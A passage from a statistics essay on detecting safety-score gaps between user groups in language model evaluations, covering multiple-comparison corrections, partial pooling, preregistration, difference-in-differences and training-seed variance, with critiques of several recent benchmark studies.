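$$\text{true variance} = \text{observed variance of the scores} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to a 1954 paper by Cochran. In the example, the observed variance is 2.20 and the average squared standard error is 0.95. Subtracting gives an estimated true variance of about 1.25, or a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero. With only ten groups, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is wide, from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. The estimate still includes any differences in the judge's errors between groups and any quirks of single personas.

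The usual bootstrap gives badly wrong confidence intervals for this estimate. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the original data, so subtracting the noise once isn't enough. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally good groups, the 95 percent bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. After subtracting the noise from both sources, roughly twice the usual amount, the intervals contained zero more than 99 percent of the time.

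The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data who earned more than $50,000, then compared how often it correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero for both.

### Which pairs differ?

Eight of the 45 pairs in the example are significant at the ordinary 5 percent level. Some of those are probably flukes, and there are two common ways to deal with them.

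Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5 percent. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The smallest p-value here, for the top group against the bottom one, is 0.0005, which is below its limit of 0.0011. The next is 0.003, which is above its limit, so only the first pair differs significantly after the correction.

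The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. For a rate of 10 percent, the tester finds the largest rank $k$ at which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.10 \times k/45$, and accepts all pairs up to that rank. That gives four pairs. (At 5 percent, it gives only the one that Holm found.)

The Holm correction suits a claim that will stand on its own, such as a published statement that a model is less safe for a named group. False discovery rate control suits screening, where the tester wants a shortlist of groups to retest with new prompts and can tolerate a few wrong entries. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, used false discovery rate control for its main analysis and Holm as a stricter check. Many of its findings remained significant under false discovery rate control,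 but fewer did under Holm.

Either correction has to cover every comparison the tester ran, including any left out of the write-up, which is why *evalci* applies it to all pairs automatically. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 paired tests between personas, across four models and 18 exam subjects. Only five were significant, and two remained so after a correction applied separately to sex, ethnicity and migrant status. If nothing differed and the tests were well calibrated, about 36 would be significant by chance. With only five, the tests were probably very conservative, as McNemar's test can be when few answers differ between personas. The results give some reassurance that there are no large gaps in exam accuracy, but the tests could easily have missed small ones.

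Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the sample a study needs. To detect a true gap between 95 and 92 percent with 80 percent power, a study needs about 1,060 separate prompts per group for a single pair, but about 2,260 at Holm's first step among 45 pairs. Making fewer comparisons reduces the number needed. A tester who named one pair in advance needs no correction for it. Comparing each group with everyone else takes ten tests instead of 45, and in the example it singles out the bottom group (p = 0.012 after correction).

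### When every group gets the same prompts

The chi-squared test above assumes separate prompts. For shared prompts, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, gives a method that carries over well from comparing models to comparing groups. It extends Miller's paired comparison to any number of models by writing each score as a sum:

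$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ scores above or below that average, and $\delta_i$ is how easy question $i$ is for all models. This is a mixed model because the $\alpha$ terms are fixed quantities to estimate and the $\delta$ terms are random draws from a population of questions. An overall test checks whether all the $\alpha$ terms are zero, and corrected pairwise tests follow only if it finds a difference.

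Mandujano Reyes applied this to six models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 1,497 exam questions in 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 23.8 to 29.1 percent. The overall test gave p = 0.0005, but p = 0.013 when it ignored that the models had answered the same questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after. One of those three was borderline, because a slightly different but equally defensible analysis gave p = 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033.

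In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests of all six pairs found at least one false difference in 19.2 percent of studies. The rate would be about 26 percent if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false differences in the same studies.

To use the method for user populations, replace "model" with "group", so that $\alpha_g$ is how much safer or less safe the model is for group $g$, and $\delta_i$ is how easily prompt $i$ draws a safe response from everyone. Three changes are needed:

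- A study with several personas per group should add a random term for each persona, so that the standard errors include the variation between personas.
- If a group might do worse only on some topics, the model needs a random term for each combination of group and topic. A term for the topic alone cancels when one group's score is subtracted from another's.
- Safety labels are yes-or-no and mostly yes, so a logistic version, which models the log odds of a safe response, fits better than the linear one above.

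Leaving out a term can inflate the standard error. Mandujano Reyes first included a term for the subject but not for the individual question, which ignored the pairing and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference instead of 1.30. Software can also quietly ignore the clustering. With weakly clustered yes-or-no data, it sometimes estimated the variance between clusters as zero. I expect this to happen more often with safety scores near 100 percent, because there are few failures from which to estimate that variance.

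### Partial pooling

The group with 92.0 percent probably had some bad luck as well as a lower true score. Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the group has less data. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give this version among others:

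$$\text{pooled score} = \text{mean} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,(\text{observed score} - \text{mean})$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between groups, 1.25 in the example. With 500 prompts, the fraction is 1.25/(1.25 + 0.95), or 0.57. The bottom group moves from 92.0 to 93.3 percent, the top group moves from 97.0 to 96.1, and the gap between them shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.8. For a score of 92 percent and other amounts of data:

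| Prompts | Weight on the group's own score | Pooled score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.12 | 94.7% |
| 500 | 0.57 | 93.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.93 | 92.2% |

Pooled estimates are biased for any one group, but they are closer to the truth on average. Herlihy and colleagues drew repeated samples from a large set of hospital records and found that several pooling methods were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, found the same when estimating language models' accuracy on individual topics from small sets of questions.

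Pooling also lets us estimate how likely a group is to be below average by a given amount, which is more useful than calling a difference "significant". If we treat the mean and the true spread as known, the bottom group has a 99 percent chance of being below average, an 83 percent chance of being at least one point below, and a 35 percent chance of being at least two points below.

Some statisticians think pooling makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) take this view in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, because one model estimates all the groups together. Pooling does shrink chance differences before anyone compares the groups, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false findings, so a tester who has promised to keep that rate at 5 percent still needs Holm's correction. Pooled scores also depend on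 each other, as *Model-based metrics* (2021) points out, so the interval for the gap between two groups has to come from the joint model, not from their separate intervals.

#### Can pooling hide harm to a small group?

Pulling small groups' scores towards the overall average can hide real differences, as it did in American hospital ratings. Medicare's website Hospital Compare published death rates after heart attacks, using a model that pulled small hospitals towards the national average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*. No small hospital had enough patients to show on its own that it differed from the average. Taken together, small hospitals clearly had higher death rates, which the model hid from the patients who most needed to know.

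The same could happen to speakers of small languages. If five languages have 50 prompts each and all score 88 percent, pooling with the spread from the example would raise each estimate to 94.2 percent. But together the five have 30 failures in 250 prompts, and the Wilson interval for their joint score runs from 83 to 92 percent, entirely below the pooled estimate.

George and colleagues still pooled, but they pulled each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals with a similar number of patients. They also checked whether the predictions for all small hospitals, taken together, matched what had happened to their patients. A safety tester can do the same by pulling the scores for rare languages towards those of other rare languages and checking them as a group. Reporting the raw score and the number of prompts next to the pooled score also helps.

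Dropping pooling wouldn't protect small groups either. Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts tend to exclude very small groups or merge them into "other", which hides harm more thoroughly than pooling does. A hospital regulator can't increase the number of heart attack cases to study, but a safety tester using personas or translations can run another 1,000 prompts for the group in question. Pooling is mainly needed for records of real users, where the tester can't control group sizes.

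### Intersections of traits

A model may respond well to older users and to non-native speakers but badly to older non-native speakers. Checking for this requires splitting users into more groups, with fewer people in each. In one sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues counted 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than ten patients.

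The number of comparisons grows quickly as more traits are combined. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) combine sex, race, education, income and age into 384 groups, which makes 73,536 pairs to compare. Even in their simulated survey of 33,000 people, some groups have fewer than ten people.

The models that Evans and colleagues and Herlihy and colleagues describe estimate each group's score partly from the scores of groups that share a trait with it. In the simplest form, each trait adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a baseline score, and the estimate for a combination of traits lies between the group's own score and the score predicted by adding these amounts. If an AI model scores 96 percent for young native speakers, one point less for older users and two points less for non-native speakers,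 the prediction for older non-native speakers is 93 percent. If that group scored 86 percent on 50 prompts, and true scores typically differ from such predictions by one point, the pooled estimate is 92.5 percent.

Shrinking each group's score toward the sum of its traits' separate effects is better than shrinking it toward the overall mean, but it most reduces the estimates of harms specific to a combination of traits, which are what an intersectional analysis looks for. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender alone could explain. A tester who suspects something similar should test for it directly, by comparing a model that only adds the traits' effects with one that allows extra effects for combinations. If prompts are split equally among the four combinations of two languages and two age groups, detecting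 that the language gap is three points wider among older users takes about four times as many prompts as detecting a three-point language gap overall.

When many groups are compared at once, finding no difference is weak evidence that the groups are equal. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in how often a model missed patients who were later readmitted, but the intervals were so wide that the researchers called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal performance. Evans and colleagues warn that their method handles small groups better than some other methods but doesn't remove the problem.

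Each group also needs a sensible comparison group. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for medical imaging, avoids testing all pairs by comparing each group with people who differ on every trait that defines it. For instance, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This reduces the number of tests but leaves out younger men and older women, so it can't show whether a difference comes from age, gender or the combination.

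### Choices made after seeing the data

All the corrections above require knowing how many comparisons were made, which is easy to lose track of. Ten groups and five harm categories give 225 pairwise comparisons, of which about 11 will be significant by chance. If each category has 100 prompts per group, the expected gap between the best and worst groups within a single category is 6.7 points even when there are no real differences. An author who notices that the model "fails older users on medical questions" and then tests only that difference has in effect made all 225 comparisons, even though only one was formally tested.

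Removing prompts can do as much harm as choosing groups. Suppose two groups, A and B, get the same 300 prompts. On eight prompts only A gets an unsafe response, and on another eight only B does, so there is no gap. The tester then reviews the prompts and drops seven as ambiguous, all from the eight where only A got an unsafe response. This creates a gap of 2.4 percentage points in A's favour, with p = 0.04. It can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for faults in results that surprise them.

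Language models make it unusually easy to test different experimental choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying the model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers. The experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

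The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan with a date before collecting the data. For a comparison of many groups, the plan should fix:

- the groups, how the tester will define membership, and which comparisons are primary
- the harm categories and their weights in the overall score
- the exact prompts, and the rule for excluding any of them
- the versions and settings of the tested model and the judge, and what happens to missing or unreadable answers
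- the overall test, the correction, and the set of comparisons it covers

Vaccaro's template also has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried during development. This matters because a researcher may have kept a prompt after fifteen revisions because it produced a gap. When prompts still need work, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests registering in stages. Analyses outside the plan are still worth reporting, as long as the author labels them exploratory.

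Preregistration can fail when the model is already public, because the tester can run everything first and register afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to run the analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. They used two tasks with no real effect and looked for set-ups that produced a false one. The false effect failed to appear in the next model in 73.9 percent of cases on the first task and 72.7 percent on the second. The second figure is close to what chance alone would give. That task had 100 items and counted any result of 53 percent or more as a false effect when the true value was 50, and coin flips would fall below that threshold 69 percent of the time. This doesn't count against the protocol, because a fresh test should filter out chance results as well as effects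 produced by tuning prompts.

For safety gaps, the protocol suits claims about language models in general. It can't confirm a gap in one model, because the next release may have fixed it. For a single model, the best substitute is to write fresh prompts. The tester can write 1,000, set aside a random half, search the other half for groups and categories with possible gaps, and then register one or two comparisons to run on the half set aside. Related wordings of a request have to stay in the same half, or the second test will partly repeat the first.

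## When a gap is evidence about alignment generalization

A gap in the final scores may predate safety training or reflect weaker language ability, so a tester also needs scores from before the training. Differences in ability can be large. When Yoon and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on tasks unrelated to safety, it scored 77.8 percent in English and 67.6 percent in Thai. A copy without its refusal mechanism scored 77.1 and 66.4 percent, so the ten-point gap in ability doesn't come from refusals.

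### Difference in differences

The invented model from the first section scored 70 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B before alignment training, and 95 and 92 percent after it. The difference in differences is the change for one group minus the change for the other:

$$(p_A^{\text{after}} - p_A^{\text{before}}) - (p_B^{\text{after}} - p_B^{\text{before}}) = 25 - 32 = -7 \text{ points}$$

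The negative sign means that training raised B's score by more. Anything that lowers B's score equally before and after training, such as harder prompts, cancels out.

The price is more noise, because the result now depends on four scores. With $n$ separate prompts for each of them,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum runs over all four. With 300 prompts per score, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the final gap alone. The interval for the difference in differences runs from −15.6 to 1.6 points, so this study couldn't tell which group gained more.

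If all four scores were equally noisy, a tester would need twice as many prompts per score to detect a difference in differences as to detect an ordinary gap, and four times as many responses in total. The actual requirement is higher because the scores before training are closer to 50 percent, which makes them noisier. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference in differences, the tester needs about 4,980 prompts per score, or 19,900 responses in total, compared with 2,120 responses for the final gap.

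Using the same prompts for both groups, before and after training, greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. The tester computes the difference in differences for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation across the $n$ prompts by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error. Suppose the groups' results differ on 15 percent of prompts before training and on 5 percent after it, and the two sets of differences are unrelated. The variance per prompt is then about 0.19, and about 1,650 prompts are enough.

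Difference in differences assumes that safety training which generalized perfectly would have changed both groups' scores by the same amount. This assumption can fail when the model understands one group's prompts poorly, because it can't learn to refuse requests it doesn't understand. The analysis would then show a real shortfall for that group, but more safety data might not fix it. A tester can check whether poor comprehension explains the gap by repeating the analysis on prompts that the model summarizes correctly for both groups.

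### Percentage points and log odds

Whether two groups gained "the same amount" also depends on the scale. In the invented example, training raised B's score by more percentage points than A's. But it cut A's unsafe responses by a factor of six, from 30 percent to 5, and B's by a factor of five, from 40 percent to 8. Percentage points are a poor measure of training's effect near the top of the scale, because a group that starts at 70 percent safe can't gain more than 30 points.

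The log odds of a safe response, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no such ceiling. Here are the same results on both scales, with log odds in brackets:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 70% (0.85) | 95% (2.94) | 25 points (2.10) |
| Group B | 60% (0.41) | 92% (2.44) | 32 points (2.04) |
| Gap | 10 points (0.44) | 3 points (0.50) | −7 points (0.06) |

In log odds, training did practically the same for both groups. The −7 points are therefore weak evidence that it worked better for B.

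Points remain the better measure of total harm, but log odds are better for comparing the effect of training on groups that started at different levels. It's safest to report both and to be wary of a conclusion that holds on only one. (If one group was ahead before training and the other is ahead after it, both scales will agree on the direction of the change.)

Converting the scores to log odds doesn't reduce the noise. The variance of one score's log odds is about $1/(np(1-p))$, so with 300 prompts per score, the difference of 0.06 has a margin of error of 0.75.

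### Aligned and unaligned models in six languages

Yoon and colleagues' study of four models with downloadable weights comes close to this design. For the "before" model, they use the copy without refusals instead of the raw pre-trained model, which hardly follows instructions.

They published the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts for each model and language. The rates are consistent with 315 prompts per language. This table compares English with the average of Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In the last three columns, a positive number means that English did better:

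| Model | Unsafe in English, without → with alignment | Unsafe in other languages | Gap without alignment | Gap with alignment | Difference in differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.5% → 7.9% | 33.3% → 13.1% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% → 6.7% | 64.4% → 5.2% | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8% → 5.4% | 83.9% → 6.7% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.7% → 6.7% | 76.6% → 7.0% | −2.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

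Alignment reduced unsafe responses slightly more in English for all four models. But if we treat the responses as independent, each difference in differences has a margin of error of five to seven points, so none is distinguishable from zero.

Llama in Vietnamese shows how a baseline can change the conclusion. The aligned model gave unsafe responses to 16.2 percent of the Vietnamese prompts and 7.9 percent of the English ones. That gap of 8.3 points is the largest of the 20 gaps with English, and its interval runs from 3.2 to 13.3. More than half of it, 4.4 points, was also present in the copy without refusals. The difference in differences is 3.8 points, with an interval from −5.1 to 12.7. (In log odds it is 0.60, right on the border of significance.)

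The copy of Llama with its refusal mechanism removed is also a doubtful baseline. It still responded safely to about 70 percent of the harmful English prompts, compared with only 16 percent for Gemma's copy, so the removal probably left much of Llama's safety training in place.

#### The cost of safety training

The study's main question was how much less helpful alignment makes a model when users ask for something harmless. Yoon and colleagues define "Safety Cost" as how often a judge model rates the unaligned copy's response as more helpful than the aligned model's. They measured it on 300 prompts per language that look risky but aren't. Subtracting the Safety Cost in English from the Safety Cost in another language gives a difference in differences.

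Averaged over the five languages, the cost was higher than in English by 19.3 points for Gemma 3, 10.9 for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 for Llama, but it was 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The margin for such an average is at most about six points, so the results for Gemma and both Qwen models are unlikely to be prompt noise. The paper's abstract says that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost, but only two of the four models fit that claim.

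Yoon and colleagues argue that alignment has little downside for Qwen3 outside English because the model's safety mechanism fails to engage there. The rates of unsafe responses give this explanation little support, since alignment cut Qwen3's rate by 69.5 points in the other languages, nearly as much as the 72.1 points in English.

There is better evidence that safety training causes the larger loss of helpfulness in some languages for Gemma and Qwen2.5. If removing refusals had changed general helpfulness more in some languages than in others, the same gaps should appear on ordinary instructions. Yoon and colleagues tested 300 ordinary instructions, and the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and −0.1 for Qwen2.5. That leaves 13.1 and 11.0 points that appear only when a prompt looks risky. Response length explains part of this remainder. Among pairs of responses with similar lengths, the gaps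 on risky-looking prompts were 13.3 and 8.0 points before subtracting the gaps on ordinary instructions.

They also ran a small experiment without modified copies. Starting from the pre-trained Qwen3-8B-Base, they trained two models on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One model also got 20,000 ordinary examples, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The judge's preference rate for the model without safety examples was 57.9 percent in English and averaged 41.6 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, where 50 percent means no preference. The models differed only in their training data, so this is direct evidence that English safety training affects English responses differently from responses in the other languages. However, the evidence concerns helpfulness and rests on a single pair of trained models.

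### How much training runs differ

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. Repeating the training with another seed produces a somewhat different model. This variation doesn't matter for a claim about one released model, since that is the only one its users use. But a claim that a training *method* generalizes poorly is about all the models the method could produce, so it needs evidence from several training runs with different seeds.

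Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such runs vary. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting the pre-training text). They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters. They tested how often each of these failed to refuse 3,212 adversarial prompts.

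A single model's non-refusal rate estimated the average for its recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pre-training runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points ($3.44/\sqrt{3}$). The recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models, the pre-training run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent.

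Those figures describe overall rates. If a seed makes the model more cautious with everyone, that effect largely cancels in the gap between two populations, and only effects that differ by group remain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured group gaps directly in speech models trained with six seeds. Expanding the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the confidence interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. A larger test set measures one model more precisely but doesn't show how the next training run would turn out.

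Most of that variation came from some runs being less accurate overall, since the accent measure correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate. But the runs also generalized very differently. On held-out recordings from the same domain as the training data, the six runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On another dataset they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst.

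Safety scores can also vary when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless data with five seeds per set-up. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests depending on the seed, though some of that difference may be run noise. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which used two seeds for refusal training, the largest differences between seeds were 2.3 points in the unsafe rate and 8.0 points in over-refusal. These are the largest of many differences in each study, so a typical one would be smaller.

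#### How many runs to train

Suppose the gap between two populations has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ from one training run to the next. If a tester trains $R$ models with each of two methods, the variance of the difference between the methods' gaps can't fall below

$$\frac{2\sigma_t^2}{R}$$

however many prompts the tester uses. If $\sigma_t$ is 1.5 points, a single run per method leaves a standard error of at least 2.1 points. Detecting a three-point change in the gap would take at least four runs per method by the usual power formula. The real number is about six, because the tester also has to estimate $\sigma_t$ from these few runs.

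That estimate can be very poor. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the 95 percent interval for that standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in that study.

Pre-training is expensive, so most testers can repeat only the safety training. Repeating it is enough to support a claim about a safety-training method applied to one particular base model. Testers should use several base models to support a claim about base models in general.

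### MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest recent claims that alignment fails to generalize between groups. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 adversarial prompts that try to get a model to produce hateful content about one of 16 groups. The English prompts cover 13 groups and the Portuguese prompts cover nine, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. The groups are the targets of the hateful content, not users, so the gaps show which groups a model protects from it.

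Fourteen models answered the prompts, and the safety score within a single model varied by up to 42 points between groups. The larger models scored at least 15 points above their average on prompts about Black people and 7 to 20 points below it on prompts about people with physical disabilities. Brito and colleagues conclude that alignment teaches models "group-specific safeguards" instead of a general notion of harm, and that larger models make the disparity worse.

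Prompt noise can't explain a gap of 42 points. No interval extends more than 2.5 points to either side, and even the largest of many chance differences would be far smaller. But many smaller deviations are uncertain. The interval includes the model's own average in 56 of the 182 English combinations of model and group (about 31 percent).

The paper also reports that no group's deviation changed sign when the prompts were resampled 1,000 times. This is hard to reconcile with the 56 intervals, because an interval that includes zero normally means that the deviation changed sign in at least 25 of the resamples.

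#### Are the prompts equally hard?

Each prompt is based on a hateful text about its own group, so the attacks differ between groups, although the paper describes them as identical. If the texts about disabled people are milder or subtler, models will refuse fewer of those prompts even if they treat every group alike. The intervals don't account for this, because resampling the same texts can't show whether one group's texts are easier to refuse than another's.

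The Portuguese results make this explanation less likely. They come from a different collection of texts, yet the seven groups covered in both languages rank in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.86). Prompts about Black people rank first in both languages, and prompts about disability rank last. The scores span 9 points in Portuguese, compared with 20 in English. Both collections could still contain milder texts about the same groups. A cleaner test would take texts that make sense for several groups, change only the name of the group and analyse the results as pairs.

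#### Could the judges have caused the gaps?

Three judge models voted on each response. In a sample of 2,112 responses, their majority verdict agreed with human labels on 91.3 percent of the English responses and 89.6 percent of the Portuguese ones. The sample had only 96 responses per group in each language, and the paper doesn't report accuracy by group.

A preliminary judge had called about half of the 96 responses unsafe. With 48 unsafe responses per group, the difference between two groups in the judges' specificity has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the tested models gave unsafe responses to the majority of prompts, so specificity matters more here than in a test with high scores. If three quarters of the responses are unsafe, an 11-point difference in specificity would move the gap by about eight points. The judges' errors could therefore explain many of the smaller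 gaps, which is a reason to correct for them within each group, but they couldn't explain a gap of 42 points.

#### Does the gap come from alignment?

Even a real gap doesn't show that safety training covered some groups and missed others. A model may have learned in pre-training to recognize racism more readily than prejudice against disabled people, and the same safety training would then produce unequal scores. Brito and colleagues tested only finished models. Running the benchmark on versions without safety training would help separate these explanations.

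The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, a limitation noted in the paper, so a model may score high for one group partly because it refuses any request that mentions that group, even a harmless one.

#### Do larger models widen the disparity?

The claim about size rests largely on the spread between groups, measured as the standard deviation of their scores. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.4 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 6.2 points in the 32-billion one, about fifteenfold. But the average score rose too, from 2 to 16 percent. When a model complies with almost everything, its scores have no room to differ. Dividing the spread by $p(1-p)$ converts it approximately to log odds:

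| Model | Average safety score | Spread in points | Spread in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.26 |

On the log-odds scale, the spread in the Qwen3 family rises a little more than twofold. But with 2,000 prompts per group and a score of 2 percent, chance alone produces a spread of about 0.3 points, which is most of the smaller model's 0.4. Removing that noise leaves a spread of about 0.13 in log odds, so the true increase may be three- or fourfold. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded. The disparity seems to grow with model size in this family, but by far less than fifteenfold.

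The paper reports the same upward trend in points for the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which is some support for a general pattern. However, each family has only one model of each size, and the developers may have trained the sizes differently. Brito and colleagues point out that Llama 3.2 1B is a counterexample. It is the smallest Llama tested, yet it has a higher average score than Qwen3 32B and a smaller spread on either scale.

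### Leaving a group out of training

Brito and colleagues also tested generalization much more directly. They used direct preference optimization to train a Llama model with about one billion parameters to prefer refusals over its own harmful responses. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data. Even so, the model's safety score on the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans rose from 32 to 73 percent.

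The 41-point gain is far larger than its margin of error from prompt noise, which is about three points, and far larger than the seed differences in the studies above. So refusals learned on other groups carried over to a group left out of this training. That counts against the idea that models can only memorize safeguards group by group. It doesn't show how well the 14 models' original safety training generalized, and that training may have generalized worse.

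To judge how complete the transfer was, we also need the gain for the groups in the training data, which the paper doesn't give. If their score also rose by 41 points, the transfer was complete. If it rose by 62 points, from 36 to 98 percent, the left-out group got about two thirds of the benefit. It would be better to compare the model with a second one trained on all the groups and tested on the same Native American prompts.

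The gain could also have causes other than a broader notion of harm. All the prompts in the benchmark are built in similar ways, so the model may have learned to recognize their form. Brito and colleagues tested this by leaving out one type of adversarial prompt instead of a group. The score on that type rose from 6 to 39 percent, which suggests that form explains part of the gain but not all of it. The model may also have learned to refuse more requests of every kind, but testing this would require harmless prompts.

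The same design would work for user populations. A tester could train one model on safety examples from every age group and another on examples from everyone except people over 70, then compare the two models' scores for people over 70. Repeating this for each age group would show whether the result depends on which group is left out, and testing the models on harmless requests would show any increase in over-refusal.

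### Predicting new cases from trained ones

Training with one group left out gives a before-and-after comparison. Testing many differently trained models can also show what score to expect for a new group, given the score for a trained one. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did this with topics instead of user groups in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* ("Persona" here means a pattern in the model's own behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, not a description of the user.) They trained five models on bad advice in one domain, such as medicine, using many training settings. Then they measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that domain and in others, such as home repairs.

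The two rates fell close to a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Like log odds, it stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. As an invented example, if the intercept $\alpha$ is −0.5 and the slope $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice in 50 percent of cases in the trained domain is predicted to do so in 31 percent of cases in the new one. If it gives unsafe advice in 90 percent of cases in the trained domain, the prediction for the new one is 61 percent.

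For medicine and home repairs, a single line fitted all five models and accounted for 97 percent of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training different layers changed the line's slope, which was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

A model that is less safe for group B may simply have had weak safety training, in which case more of the same training would raise both groups' scores along the usual line. If a new training method puts B's score below that line, the method generalizes worse to B than other methods do. In the invented example, B is 0.27 probits behind A before training and 0.24 behind after it. Training shifted both groups' scores by nearly the same amount, so the remaining three-point gap is not evidence of poor generalization.

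The published lines aren't precise enough to judge a gap that small. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 points. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was less accurate than the left-out model's average. The researchers also list only one seed for their main training runs, and they taught models harmful behaviour, which may spread differently from safe behaviour.

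A tester would therefore have to fit a new line for the two populations, using models with a wide range of safety scores. An easy way to get such models is to save copies of one model at several points during training, though copies from the same run aren't independent. The tester also needs many prompts for each score, because noise in group A's scores flattens the fitted slope and can make generalization to group B look worse than it is.

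## A full study design for a three-point gap

Suppose a tester expects a model to score about 95 percent for group A and 92 percent for group B. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, the standard error of the estimated gap can be at most 3/2.80, or 1.07 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the variances from prompts, personas and human labels can total at most (3/2.80)², or 1.15.

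### The error budget

One design that fits has four steps:

1. The tester writes 1,200 harmful requests and sends each one to the model twice, once on behalf of A and once on behalf of B.
2. The requests are in 20 blocks of 60. Each block gets one persona from A and one from B, so there are 20 personas per group.
3. A judge model labels all 2,400 responses.
4. People label every response that the judge flags as unsafe, plus a random 500 of those it passes in each group, without seeing its verdicts.

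The three variances add up to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{D-d^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{K} + \sum_{g} w_g^2\,u_g(1-u_g)\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{N_g}\right)$$

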